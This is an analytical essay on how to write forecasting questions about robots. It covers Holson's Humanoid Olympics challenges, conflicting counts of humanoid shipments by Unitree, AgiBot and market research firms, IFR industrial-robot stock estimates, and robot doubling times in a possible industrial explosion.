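In September 2025 Holson in effect tested single-task definitions by posting fifteen challenges, with a bronze, silver and gold event in each of five categories: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs. The gold events included hanging up a dress shirt that starts inside out, unlocking a door with a key, peeling an orange and washing a greasy pan. He demonstrated the events himself. He chose tasks that he thought would be too hard for robots with the usual cameras and simple grippers, and expected the bronze events to take a month or two, most of the rest another six months, and the hardest a year or more.

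On 22 December, Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, announced that it had passed a gold event in three categories and a silver in the other two. Scientific American counted 11 of the 15 events as complete. Another company, Sunday Robotics, had rolled up matched socks for a bronze. According to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), its engineers fine-tuned their existing robot model, π0.6, on each task, with less than nine hours of new data for most of them. The company's robot couldn't peel the orange with its gripper, so it used a tool. This broke the rules, so the company didn't count it.

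In Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, the events no one had yet completed were going through a self-closing push door, hanging up the dress shirt, peeling the orange without a tool and using a key with only one hand. Star Motion Era, a Chinese company, then claimed to have peeled the orange. According to BestHub's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, its robot did so without a tool in 1 minute 47 seconds, against 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* made the same claim on 10 April 2026. These are the company's own figures for its robot.

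The evidence that this reflects general ability is stronger than it first looks. Physical Intelligence didn't choose the tasks, and it says that no robot had done them before. Each task took only a few hours of data. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model without the robot pre-training, and this version failed every task, getting only 9% of the way through on average. So the success seems to come from what the robot model had already learned about handling objects. Holson had believed that spreading peanut butter needed a sense of force and that keys and socks needed many-fingered hands. He wrote that he "was wrong on all those counts", in a passage reprinted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

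There is some evidence that the test was too narrow. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average across the tasks, which is far too low for a household appliance but enough for a contest decided by one uncut video. Holson also warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. Epoch AI noticed that the robot lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks.

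The narrow reading is right about the robots, since each could do a task that people had just taught it, in roughly the place where they taught it. But the contest did show that the training method is fairly general, because one model learned very different skills with little new data for each. A forecasting question could usefully track the hours of new data needed per new task, which Physical Intelligence published. A test of the robot itself would keep the tasks secret until the day of the test and count every attempt.

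The medal levels were also a poor guide to how hard the events were for a robot. Physical Intelligence thought the silver-medal peanut butter sandwich was harder than the gold-medal key. A question writer who chooses one task because it looks hard to a person could misjudge its difficulty in the same way.

Holson's second round has harder events, such as separating an egg yolk using the shell, hammering in a nail and putting on a duvet cover. Some respond to complaints about the first round. For example, commenters had said that robots merely waved sponges around, so a robot must now remove a large ketchup spill without leaving any residue. But teams still know the tasks in advance and still need only one video. Holson also gave up asking companies for footage at normal speed, although entrants may take at most ten times as long as a person (46 minutes for the duvet cover). A judge can't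 check that limit on a sped-up video unless the shot includes a clock.

Even a fair win in the contest wouldn't mean a product was ready. Holson points out that Waymo had cars driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Still, the contest led him to lower his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

### What robots could do by late 2026

At the start of the year, robots were a long way from meeting most of these definitions. The closest Epoch AI found to furniture assembly was a robot in Berkeley that held planks in place while a person put in the screws. Nobody had tried using a robot to connect the cables inside a computer case, though CATL, a Chinese battery company, said that its humanoids plugged connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability. Laundry was the most advanced of Barnett's categories. DYNA Robotics' robots folded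 more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and customers accepted 99% of them, but folding towels is only a small part of his laundry entry. No general-purpose robot had cooked pasta or made a salad.

Generalist AI's announcements later in the year give a rough idea of how much reliability a robot loses when the task is new. In April the company said that its GEN-1 model reached "production-level success rates" on a range of skills, and Ars Technica reported 99% reliability in the headline of *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). According to The Robot Report, the company added that some tasks need more than 99% to be useful. In August, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten new tasks after one demonstration of each. IoT Tech News (2026) calls the success rates modest and the tasks short and simple.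 The 40-point gap is large but only indicative, because the two sets of tasks weren't the same. The 59% is also far below Barnett's 95%.

The results were similar at the World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing the same month. More than 2,000 robots took part in 50 events, up from about 500 robots in 25 events a year earlier, according to Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology. Besides athletics, the Games had contests in nine practical settings, and Beijing municipal government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) mentions household tasks, industrial work and emergency rescue among them. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reported that the robots broke sprint records but had trouble with practical jobs such as hammering nails. Hammering a nail is one of Holson's second-round events, ranked below gold.

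Medals weren't much of a guide to commercial success either. Il Foglio (2026) reported that the Shanghai company AgiBot won the most medals, with 46, while Unitree, which delivers more robots than any other company, won ten.

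## Counting humanoid robots

Whether Unitree delivers more robots than any other company depends on what counts as a robot. Two market research firms put AgiBot ahead for the first half of 2026, but AgiBot's total includes wheeled models, while Unitree's published count includes only two-legged ones.

A question about the number of robots needs a unit, an event, a period, a region and a source. The unit is the kind of machine being counted. The event is what has to happen to it, whether that is being made, shipped, sold or put to work.

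The event being counted is the easiest detail to overlook. Suppose a humanoid leaves an assembly line in Hangzhou in December 2026. It ships to a rental company in January 2027, the maker books the sale in March when the customer accepts the robot, and in June it dances at a trade fair. A count of robots made would include it in 2026, a count of robots shipped or sold would include it in 2027, and a count of robots doing factory work would not include it.

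None of these events suits every purpose. Production figures show how fast an industry can make robots, but they include those sitting in a warehouse. Sales figures leave out the robots a manufacturer keeps for its own factories.

### Tesla and the thousand identical robots

The Metaculus question *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* opened in January 2024 and covers the period to the end of 2027. It resolves Yes if credible reports indicate that Tesla has made at least 1,000 humanoids "of an identical model". The event and the period are clear and the region doesn't matter, but the title, the unit and the source are problematic.

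The user exmateriae, who later announced the Epoch AI series, asked in the comments whether a thousand robots counts as "mass production". Another forecaster replied that a company able to make a thousand identical robots could make more if there were demand, and that a thousand would be a lot for fighter jets. This is half right, because a thousand identical robots would show that Tesla had settled on a design, but not that it could build them cheaply, and factories would not use humanoids that cost as much as fighter jets.

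The fine print requires two arms, two legs, a head and a torso, and the ability to walk, pick things up and carry them. The body parts are easy to check, but the robots must also work autonomously, without direct human control, and a robot looks the same on the assembly line whether software or a remote operator will run it. One commenter took Elon Musk's reluctance to call Tesla's prototypes autonomous on stage as a sign that hidden people were controlling some of them. The robots must also be identical, so if Tesla made 600 of one version and 600 of the next, a strict reader would resolve the question as No.

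The criteria name no source beyond "credible reports". One forecaster entered 99.9% in July 2024 because Musk had said Tesla aimed to have a thousand or more humanoids working in its factory in 2025. Others replied that Musk is often years late. Outside estimates are not much more reliable. According to the South China Morning Post (2026), the research firm Omdia put 2025 shipments at 150 humanoids each for Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics. Three identical round numbers look more like guesses than counts, and shipment figures would miss robots that Tesla keeps in its own factories.

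A commenter also wondered why a thousand robots should take so much longer than one, since this question stood at 11% and a related one, apparently about Tesla delivering its first robot, stood at 30%. Someone replied that Tesla could build a thousand robots for its own use before it sold any.

Manifold's *Which Humanoid Robot will first go into production?* doesn't count robots that a company uses in-house. It requires a company to deliver at least 1,000 units to at least ten customers and to plan to sell to anyone. The creator added the open-sale condition after a trader pointed out that Agility's robots were already working in Amazon warehouses. A thousand robots in Tesla's own plants could resolve the Metaculus question Yes but wouldn't count on Manifold.

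### China and "mass production"

On 18 September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Tesla an 8% chance. The same day, 124 Metaculus forecasters gave a 95% chance on *Will China be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024), which had a deadline at the end of 2025. A copy of that question on Manifold was at 99% by 16 December.

The title contains no number. Its wording probably comes from a plan by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, described in Improve the News' *China plans to mass produce humanoid robots within two years*. The industry has no agreed threshold either, according to Caixin's *Unitree Defends Robot Sales as Rival Claims Market Crown* (2026).

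Under the Tesla question's threshold, China almost certainly succeeded. Unitree (2026) says it made more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025. It had launched only four humanoid series by the following spring, so at least one of them must have passed 1,600 units that year. (A series can include several versions, so "identical" could still start an argument.)

But "mass production" can also mean output on the scale of an ordinary industrial product. In June 2026, half a year after the deadline, Fortune (2026) quoted an investor who said that without more demand, these companies couldn't really go into mass production. The same reporting mentions more than 140 Chinese manufacturers with more than 330 models, so a few thousand robots would mean only a small number of each model on average. A forecast of 95% with three months to go makes sense only if forecasters expected the question to resolve on a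 lower threshold. Someone who saw only the title could have taken the forecast as near certainty about production on an industrial scale.

### Robots sold for housework

The Threshold 2030 Open community contributed the Metaculus question *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold* (2024), which asks about worldwide sales for housework before 2031. Its community forecast was 3.47 million units on 22 October 2025, with 23 forecasters.

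"Before 2031" includes all of 2030, but Metaculus lists 31 December 2029 as both the closing date and the resolution date. Metaculus closed an earlier version to forecasts in November 2024, when the median was 4.7 million, and scheduled it to resolve that December, six years before the period ends. This may do no harm, because a resolution date is often just a guess. But a forecaster who relied on the 2029 date would leave out a year of sales, and in a fast-growing market the last year is the largest.

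The size of that error is easy to estimate. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, expects about 60,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 and half a million in 2030, according to GDN Online (2026). Steady growth between those two figures means multiplying by about 1.7 each year, which gives

60,000 + 102,000 + 173,000 + 294,000 + 500,000 ≈ 1.13 million

over the five years. The final year alone would hold 44% of the total. The sum also covers humanoids for every purpose, and it is only a third of what Metaculus users expected for housework alone. Either they expected a far steeper take-off or some of them weren't thinking hard about the purpose clause.

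That clause is the weakest part of the question, because it depends on why somebody bought a robot. A laboratory might buy a humanoid for research and use it to fold laundry. Market data don't help much. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) attributes more than 60% of shipments to entertainment, performance, data production and research together, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. That leaves at most about 3%, or fewer than 700 robots, for everything else, unless Counterpoint counts household robots as service robots. "Sold" is unclear too, since 1X rents out its Neo by the month and presumably still owns it.

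Manifold's *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots* decides which robots count by their abilities rather than the buyer's intentions. A robot must be able to do a list of household jobs, including cooking a meal, mowing a lawn and changing a toddler's nappy, without human involvement. In October 2025 the creator ruled that Neo didn't qualify because a person controls it remotely most of the time. Using abilities as the criterion makes the sales count less ambiguous, but someone has to test the robot.

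### The Manifold ladder

A threshold ladder is a set of questions that are identical except for the number or date to be reached. The humanoid ladder that includes Manifold's *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* has ten rungs for that deadline, from 2,000 robots to 2 million. On 26 June 2025, traders gave 94% for 2,000, 74% for 100,000, 43% for 500,000 and 15% for 2 million. (They also rated 10,000 likelier than 5,000, which is impossible.)

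The event is manufacture and there is no start date, so the count covers every qualifying humanoid anyone has ever made, including scrapped ones. The ladder's creator took much more care over the unit. Each robot must:

- walk upright on two legs, roughly as people do
- have hands with fingers or something similar that can grip objects
- be capable of "autonomous function without external power" for at least an hour
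- stand between 1.25 and 3 metres tall and weigh between 25 and 500 kg
- be able to lift a 5 kg box off the floor and walk 10 metres with it.

These are good tests of a single robot, and a judge with one to examine could settle most of them in an afternoon. But the question is about totals. Manufacturers don't publish how many of their robots can carry a 5 kg box, and the criteria name no source that does.

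### Applying the ladder to a Unitree G1

The G1 is Unitree's best-selling humanoid. It has two legs, weighs about 35 kg and is about 1.3 metres tall, a few centimetres above the minimum height.

The $16,000 Unitree G1 plainly doesn't qualify, because it came without hands. A trader pointed out the missing hands on Manifold's *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?*, a version of the question with a later deadline. Buyers who wanted hands had to ask Unitree for the price of the more expensive EDU version. It's less clear whether a robot counts if the buyer adds hands later, since it then has hands but wasn't manufactured with them.

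The G1 may also be unable to carry the five-kilogram box. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Humanoid Robots* (2024) gives the robot's carrying capacity as two to three kilograms. If that figure is per arm, two arms could carry four to six kilograms, and the answer would depend on the version and on how the robot held the box.

The requirement of an hour without external power can be read in two ways. If it concerns only the battery, the G1 passes, since Unitree rates the battery at about two hours. If "autonomous function" means that the robot decides for itself what to do, the answer depends on software that customers often write themselves, so the same robot could fail when it leaves the factory and pass a year later.

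The basic G1 doesn't count, but the version with hands might. Unitree's January 2026 statement gives one total for all its humanoids, so outsiders can't tell how many of each it made.

Applying the same clauses, which exclude wheeled robots, quickly shrinks the world total. Counterpoint put shipments in the first half of 2026 at just over 22,000. About 9,700 came from AgiBot, whose range includes wheeled G-series robots, according to Humanoid Guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs*. Another 7,000 came from Unitree, mostly G1s, and 1,100 from Galbot, which also makes a wheeled model. Setting aside these three companies, which account for about 80% of the total, leaves roughly 4,200 robots, some of which also have wheels.

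Many of the robots set aside would qualify, so the true number is probably well above 4,200, but the published data can't narrow it down. Even the lowest published estimates add up to about 32,000 humanoids shipped from the start of 2025 to June 2026, so a question with a 20,000 threshold would clearly resolve Yes without the clauses. With the clauses, whoever resolves it would have to guess how many of those robots had hands.

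The trader who pointed out the missing hands also predicted that production would stay below 2,500 a year until the end of the decade. Unitree alone delivered more than twice that in 2025, but the prediction may have held for that year if only robots with hands that can carry 5 kg count. On 6 December 2025, Manifold traders put the probability of a million humanoids before 2033 at 76%, surely in part because they expected the market's creator not to be strict about what counts as a humanoid.

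### Why the published counts disagree

The published totals disagree even before anyone applies the ladder's clauses.

| Period | Who counted | Worldwide | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | about 13,000 | 5,168 | about 4,200 |
| 2025 | IDC | about 18,000 | – | – |
| 2025 | Unitree | – | – | over 5,500 |
| First half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
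| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 |

*China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) gives Omdia's total for 2025, and BriefGlance's *Unitree Claims 5,500 Humanoid Robots Shipped, Igniting Market Race* gives the total from IDC, another research firm. Counterpoint expects shipments to grow 210% to more than 50,000 in 2026, which implies about 16,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the number made in 2025 is also 16,000.

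Part of the gap between Omdia's and IDC's totals is error. Omdia estimated Unitree's 2025 sales at 4,200 before Unitree had published them (Shen, 2026, *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*). Replacing that estimate with Unitree's own figure would raise Omdia's world total by about 1,300, closing only a quarter of the gap.

Whether wheeled robots are counted probably explains some of the rest. Unitree leaves its wheeled two-armed robots out of its count and suggests that others shouldn't add different types together. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) calls the wheeled Cruzr Y1 a humanoid. A firm that follows each company's own labels therefore adds different types of robot together. Unitree's prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), warns investors that the industry statistics it cites may be based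 on different definitions and aren't fully comparable.

But a disagreement over whether to count wheeled robots can't explain the gap between the two counts for 2026, because it wouldn't have affected the Unitree figures. Counterpoint's figure is about 15% higher than Smart Analytics Global's for AgiBot, which sells many wheeled robots, and nearly 19% higher for Unitree, which sells mostly legged G1s. Forbes notes that both firms rank the same five companies in the same order and give Unitree the same 31% share. The firms seem to agree on the companies' relative sizes and differ on something that affects every company's total, such as which robots count as shipped by 30 June, though neither firm's published summary settles this.

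The two firms also disagree about what the robots are for. Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 70% of shipments to industrial and commercial uses, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Counterpoint attributes more than 60% to entertainment, performance, data production and research. Both could be right if one firm classifies robots rented out for shows as "commercial" and the other as "entertainment". A question about how many humanoids work in industry could resolve either way depending on which firm's data it used.

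Counts of humanoids made, delivered and sold can differ even within one company. For 2025, Unitree reported more than 6,500 humanoids made and more than 5,500 delivered to end customers, with orders higher still. According to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), the prospectus gives 5,632 humanoids sold from 2023 to 2025. If deliveries and sales were the same, Unitree would have sold at most about 130 in 2023 and 2024 together. That's possible, but the accounts may instead record sales later than deliveries.

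By 12 August 2026, Unitree had made about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). That suggests it had made roughly 11,000 since the start of the year, compared with 5,900 or 7,000 shipped by the end of June. The extra six weeks account for some of the difference, and unsold stock may account for some too.

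Unitree is careful to exclude unfilled orders, which hints that it suspects others of including them, but no source shows that any analyst did. Confusing plans with output is the clearer danger. UBTECH aims to make 10,000 humanoids in 2026 but sold 921 full-size ones in the first half, according to KrASIA's *UBTech's full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026). The Wire China's *The Robots Are Coming!* reports that China expects to produce 100,000 in 2026, twice Counterpoint's forecast for worldwide shipments.

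Which company ranks first in humanoid robots can depend on which robots are counted. For 2025, Omdia ranked AgiBot first, but Unitree's own figure put Unitree ahead. UBTECH sold 1,079 humanoids that year and also claimed first place by counting only robots over 160 cm tall that weren't toys or remote-controlled, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026).

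The number of humanoids in regular use matters most for the robot economy, but nobody publishes a comparable count. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* found that most pilot projects hadn't got beyond short demonstrations and small controlled trials. A question writer who uses shipments instead should expect a higher number.

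### Writing a question that survives the disagreement

The simplest remedy is to let somebody else define the unit. IDC's *The Rise of Humanoid Robots* advertises quarterly figures for each manufacturer and a dedicated team in China that covers about 90% of global humanoid shipments. A question can name one such firm and adopt its definition, as the invented question about industrial robots did with the Federation. Naming several firms also protects against one of them closing its series or changing its mind about wheels. For example:

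> *Will more than 100,000 humanoid robots ship worldwide in 2027?*
>
> This question resolves Yes if at least two of Counterpoint Research, IDC and Omdia publish a 2027 shipment total above 100,000 by 30 June 2028, each using its own definition. It resolves No if at least two publish a total of 100,000 or less. Otherwise administrators will annul it. Figures for orders, production capacity or targets do not count.

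The threshold should be one on which the sources would agree. A question about 15,000 shipments in 2025 would have resolved No by Omdia's count and Yes by IDC's, so forecasters would mainly have been predicting which firm the question writer picked. At 10,000 or 30,000, both firms' counts would have given the same answer. Since their totals differed by nearly 40%, thresholds closer together than that are mostly a waste of effort.

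If the physical abilities matter, it's better to check them for each model than for each robot. The ladder's creator could have listed the qualifying models, allowed others to be added when their published specifications met every clause, and counted units of the listed models. The G1 with hands and the G1 without would be separate entries. Unitree might still publish only a combined total for the two, so the criteria would also need a rule for those totals, such as leaving them out.

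Questions about humanoid robots may be wrong to require two legs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicts that successful robots will have wheels and won't look human, according to Fortune (2026). If he's right, questions that count only two-legged robots could resolve No even as factories fill with capable machines. A question writer interested in robot labour could ask one question about two-legged robots and another that includes wheeled ones.

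Shipment trackers may miss robots that a company builds for its own use, so questions about those robots need a different source. For Tesla, a writer could ask whether the company will state in an annual report to US securities regulators that it has built more than 1,000 Optimus robots. Tesla would find it harder to exaggerate there than on an earnings call, since false statements in such filings can bring legal penalties. But the question would resolve No if Tesla built 5,000 robots and didn't disclose it in the report.

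## Measuring growth in the robot stock

Even a perfect count of the robots made each year would not show how many are at work, because new robots join those already in use and old ones wear out. One rule connects the two quantities:

> stock at the end of a year = stock at the start − robots retired + robots produced

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2025) put the stock of industrial robots at 4,663,773 at the end of 2024, up 8.9% from about 4.28 million a year earlier. Factories installed 542,076 robots during 2024, which would have brought the total to 4.82 million, so about 161,000 must have dropped out of the count. The stock grew by nearly 9% even though installations were only 0.1% higher than in 2023.

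### Doubling without acceleration

Suppose an industry starts from nothing and makes exactly 100,000 robots every year, none of which wears out.

| End of year | Stock | Time since the stock was half that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | – |
| 2 | 200,000 | 1 year |
| 4 | 400,000 | 2 years |
| 8 | 800,000 | 4 years |

If a question on whether the stock would double within twelve months opened at the end of the first year, it would resolve Yes even though production never changed. If the robots last twelve years, the stock eventually stops growing at 1.2 million.

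Something similar is happening with humanoids. Denain and Rivière find that production has been doubling every six months, or quadrupling every year. On that trend, manufacturers had made about 21,000 humanoids by the end of 2025 (16,000 that year, 4,000 in 2024, 1,000 in 2023 and so on). They shipped roughly another 21,000 in the first half of 2026, and Counterpoint's forecast of just over 50,000 for the whole year would more than triple the total. But annual production would have tripled rather than quadrupled, so its growth would have slowed.

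In an old industry, the stock's growth rate can stay modest even when installations surge, because the existing stock is large. Doubling annual installations of industrial robots from 600,000 to 1.2 million would be extraordinary, but the stock would grow by only about a fifth that year.

A better sign of acceleration is a doubling of the robot stock that takes less time than the one before it. Flat production never shortens the doubling time, and production that grows by a steady percentage eventually leads to doublings of equal length.

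### How IFR gets its stock figure

Those 161,000 retirements are inferred, not observed. IFR assumes every robot works for 12 years and then stops (Müller 2025, in *World Robotics 2025*). Its stock figure is therefore the sum of the last 12 years' installations, except in Japan, where the national robot association calculates its own. Müller doesn't expect the real stock to be observable in the foreseeable future.

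There is little evidence that robots last 12 years on average. A pilot study with manufacturers in 2000 suggested that the average might be closer to 15. German and American tax rules let companies write robots off in five or six years, though many robots last longer. Müller expects cheap robots to last less than five years.

The faster production grows, the less the assumption matters, so it would cause the least error in an industrial explosion. If robots actually last four years and production is flat, the published stock will be three times the true stock. If production instead doubles every year, most of the stock is new, so the published figure will be only about 7% too high.

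It also makes half of the forecasting problem easy. The robots that drop out of the figure for 2030 will be those installed in 2018, which IFR has already counted, so only new installations are uncertain.

IFR published its data for 2025 in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) on 24 September 2026, almost nine months after the year ended. A question about the stock at the end of 2030 should therefore resolve no earlier than autumn 2031. The stock reached 5 million in 2025, up 9%, after factories installed more than 600,000 robots. A year earlier, IFR had forecast 575,000 installations.

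Those figures also show why question writers need to specify how to calculate doubling time. The stock more than doubled in seven years, so the latest doubling took slightly less time than that. At 9% annual growth, the next doubling would take eight years. A question about whether the doubling time will be "under eight years" could therefore resolve either way, depending on the method.

Other details can catch out a question writer:

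- **Revisions.** IFR updates past installations when it gets new information. Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 workers, is the most likely to change because employment data come in late. Robotics 24/7's *IFR report* gives China 166 robots per 10,000 workers, a figure based on updated labour statistics.
- **Hidden data.** IFR won't publish a figure based on fewer than four suppliers. It moves those robots into an "unspecified" category and prints a zero in the original one, so a question about a small country or an unusual use could resolve on a zero that doesn't mean none.
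- **Access.** A PDF of the industrial volume of IFR's *World Robotics 2026* (2026) costs €1,550, and IFR sells only to businesses. Questions that rely on the free press release are easier to check.

The IFR counts a machine as an industrial robot only if it is automatically controlled and reprogrammable, moves along at least three axes, and can be adapted to different uses. This excludes remotely controlled arms and many machines built for one job, such as those that place components on circuit boards. Müller's chapter lists the industries that buy robots, but robot manufacturing has no category of its own. It presumably falls under industrial machinery, together with machine tools and farm equipment. So readers can't learn from the main source on industrial robots how many of them are making other robots.

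### Adding different robots together

Arms are only one kind of robot, and the numbers of other kinds are growing at very different speeds. Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of five kinds manufacturers made in 2025, and how fast production of each had been doubling since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
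| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

The humanoid trend is probably a poor basis for forecasts. It is much easier to go from a few hundred machines to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, not for useful work. The quadruped trend seems more reliable because those robots already do inspection and security work. Slow growth can also speed up. Production of robot arms grew quickly again in the 2010s, after a long plateau, as Chinese manufacturing expanded.

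Denain and Rivière extend the trends to 2031 and get about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These can't be annual production figures, because at a doubling every 42 months manufacturers would make only about 108 million wheeled robots in 2031. Adding up every wheeled robot ever made on that trend gives about 600 million, so the published number appears to be a running total that doesn't subtract retired robots. If robot vacuums last five years, about 380 million would be in use. A question that used 593 million for the stock would therefore set a threshold much harder to reach than its writer intended.

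Combining the five kinds of robot into one total makes it harder to detect growth in the less common ones, such as humanoids. The total is about 50 million robots in 2025, and nearly 99% of them are vacuums and drones. A tenfold rise in humanoid production would increase the total by about 0.3%, roughly one-eightieth of the 12 million or so robots already added each year.

The uncertainty about vacuums alone is larger than the number of extra humanoids. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, while Denain and Rivière's figure is 33 million wheeled robots. The categories don't quite match, but the difference of 1.2 million is about eight times the extra humanoids. On current trends, humanoids would not make up a tenth of production until about 2030, after a thousandfold rise.

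Adding the figures in IFR's separate reports on industrial and service robots also double-counts some machines and omits others. If a company mounts an arm on a wheeled platform, IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot. An industrial arm that serves drinks in a bar appears in both reports. Neither report covers military robots or most drones.

The service figures also come from a changing sample of companies. The previous edition's sample covered 294 of the 944 known manufacturers, according to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025), and IFR doesn't scale the results up to the whole industry. The report strongly discourages readers from joining figures from different editions into a time series, which a question about doubling would require.

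### Weighting the robots

Weighting robots by importance, for which price is the obvious measure, would keep vacuums from dominating the total. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) put the value of industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. If that figure is for 2024, the average industrial robot cost about $31,000. If, for illustration, a humanoid costs $20,000, a quadruped $1,600, a drone $500 and a vacuum $300, the robots made in 2025 would be worth about $35 billion. A tenfold rise in humanoids would add 8% to that total, compared with 0.3% when every robot counts equally.

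But prices fall as production grows. Forethought cites an estimate by the investment company ARK Invest that the cost of robots halves each time production doubles, though it notes that ARK doesn't provide the raw data. At that rate, twice as many robots would be worth as much as before, and a value-weighted total would stay flat even if the number of robots exploded. Counting every robot at its 2025 price would fix this for models on sale that year, but someone would have to guess a 2025 price for each later model.

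Payload, the weight a robot can carry, doesn't depend on the market. It is easy to look up for one model, but a total would require sales figures for every model, and IFR classifies robots by mechanical structure instead. Payload is also a strange measure of importance, since an arm that lifts 200 kg would count as much as 67 to 100 of Unitree's G1 humanoids, and a robot vacuum would count for nothing.

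Weighting each robot by the hours of human work it replaces would match the hypothesis most closely. Forethought's round-the-clock humanoid would count as six workers. A robot vacuum might replace an hour of sweeping a week, or none if its owner didn't sweep before. Nobody collects these figures, and they would depend on what people would have done without the robot. IFR counts leased robots by fleet size, not by hours worked.

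That leaves value as the only weight with a regular published source, and only for industrial robots. Even for those, IFR calculates market values for five countries and estimates the world total from them. For most questions, it's better to ask about each kind of robot separately than to pool them.

### Doubling time as a measure of speed

Forethought measures the speed of an industrial explosion by productivity at first, while AI systems direct human workers, and by the robot doubling time once robots start to replace those workers. The doubling time is useful because it separates growth from acceleration. If robots build robots and the technology doesn't improve, the growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. If robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles and the doubling time halves.

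Forethought starts from a doubling time of about one year. If the growth rate then doubles after every three doublings of the stock, as Forethought infers from a cost trend for the whole economy, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. The stock would grow 512-fold in five years and three months.

Both formulas in Forethought's summary table are inverted, so its worked examples are a better guide for updating the starting value with newer prices.

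The cost of new factories is the hardest part to estimate. If a company spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, it counts a tenth of that cost toward each year's robots. But if the robot stock doubles in one year, the factories have to double too, and the company has to count the full cost toward that year's robots, ten times as much. If the doubling takes two years, it has to count five times as much toward each year's robots. This is a large part of why Forethought doesn't accept its simpler estimate of five months.

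The measure also has the pooling problem, because Forethought counts robots "and other types of physical actuators", and nobody publishes a count of those. Its figure of six years for the latest doubling is close to IFR's figures for industrial robots. The pooled production of Denain and Rivière's five kinds of robot doubles in a little over three years, so a baseline that included robot vacuums would show much faster growth.

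A doubling time of one year would be about half that of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which Forethought points out have all doubled about every two years. Wars have produced faster growth. Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a sudden need forced factories to make more of a complicated product, and compared how much production multiplied each year before and after the shock. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

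| Case | Yearly multiplier before | After | Ratio | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
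| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

(FPV drones are small drones that a pilot flies through an onboard camera.)

From the cases they consider most comparable, Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock raises the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The same increase for robots would cut the doubling time to 5–8 months for quadrupeds and 10–16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. The 1.4–2.2 range excludes rubber, which grew from almost nothing, and drones, the only robots in the table.

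The 32% growth in the drone row is odd, because Denain and Rivière write that FPV production grew from small workshops to more than two million a year, which can't happen quickly at that rate. The worldwide figure is probably another pooled total, in which many civilian drones dilute the wartime surge.

Applying a ratio to the yearly multiplier also produces high growth forecasts for slow-growing industries. Production of robotic arms grows by about 9% a year, a multiplier of 1.09. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives growth of more than 50% a year. Even an industry that wasn't growing would be expected to grow by 40% a year, because the method assumes that demand is strong enough to overcome whatever was holding the industry back.

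The speed of growth is a poor test of whether the explosion has begun. American tank production doubled every six months with people doing the work, twice as fast as the rate Forethought starts with. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand at the end of 2027 could plausibly raise humanoid production to between 5 and 10 million a year by the end of 2030. Production would have to double roughly every seven months to reach that level from 16,000 in 2025.

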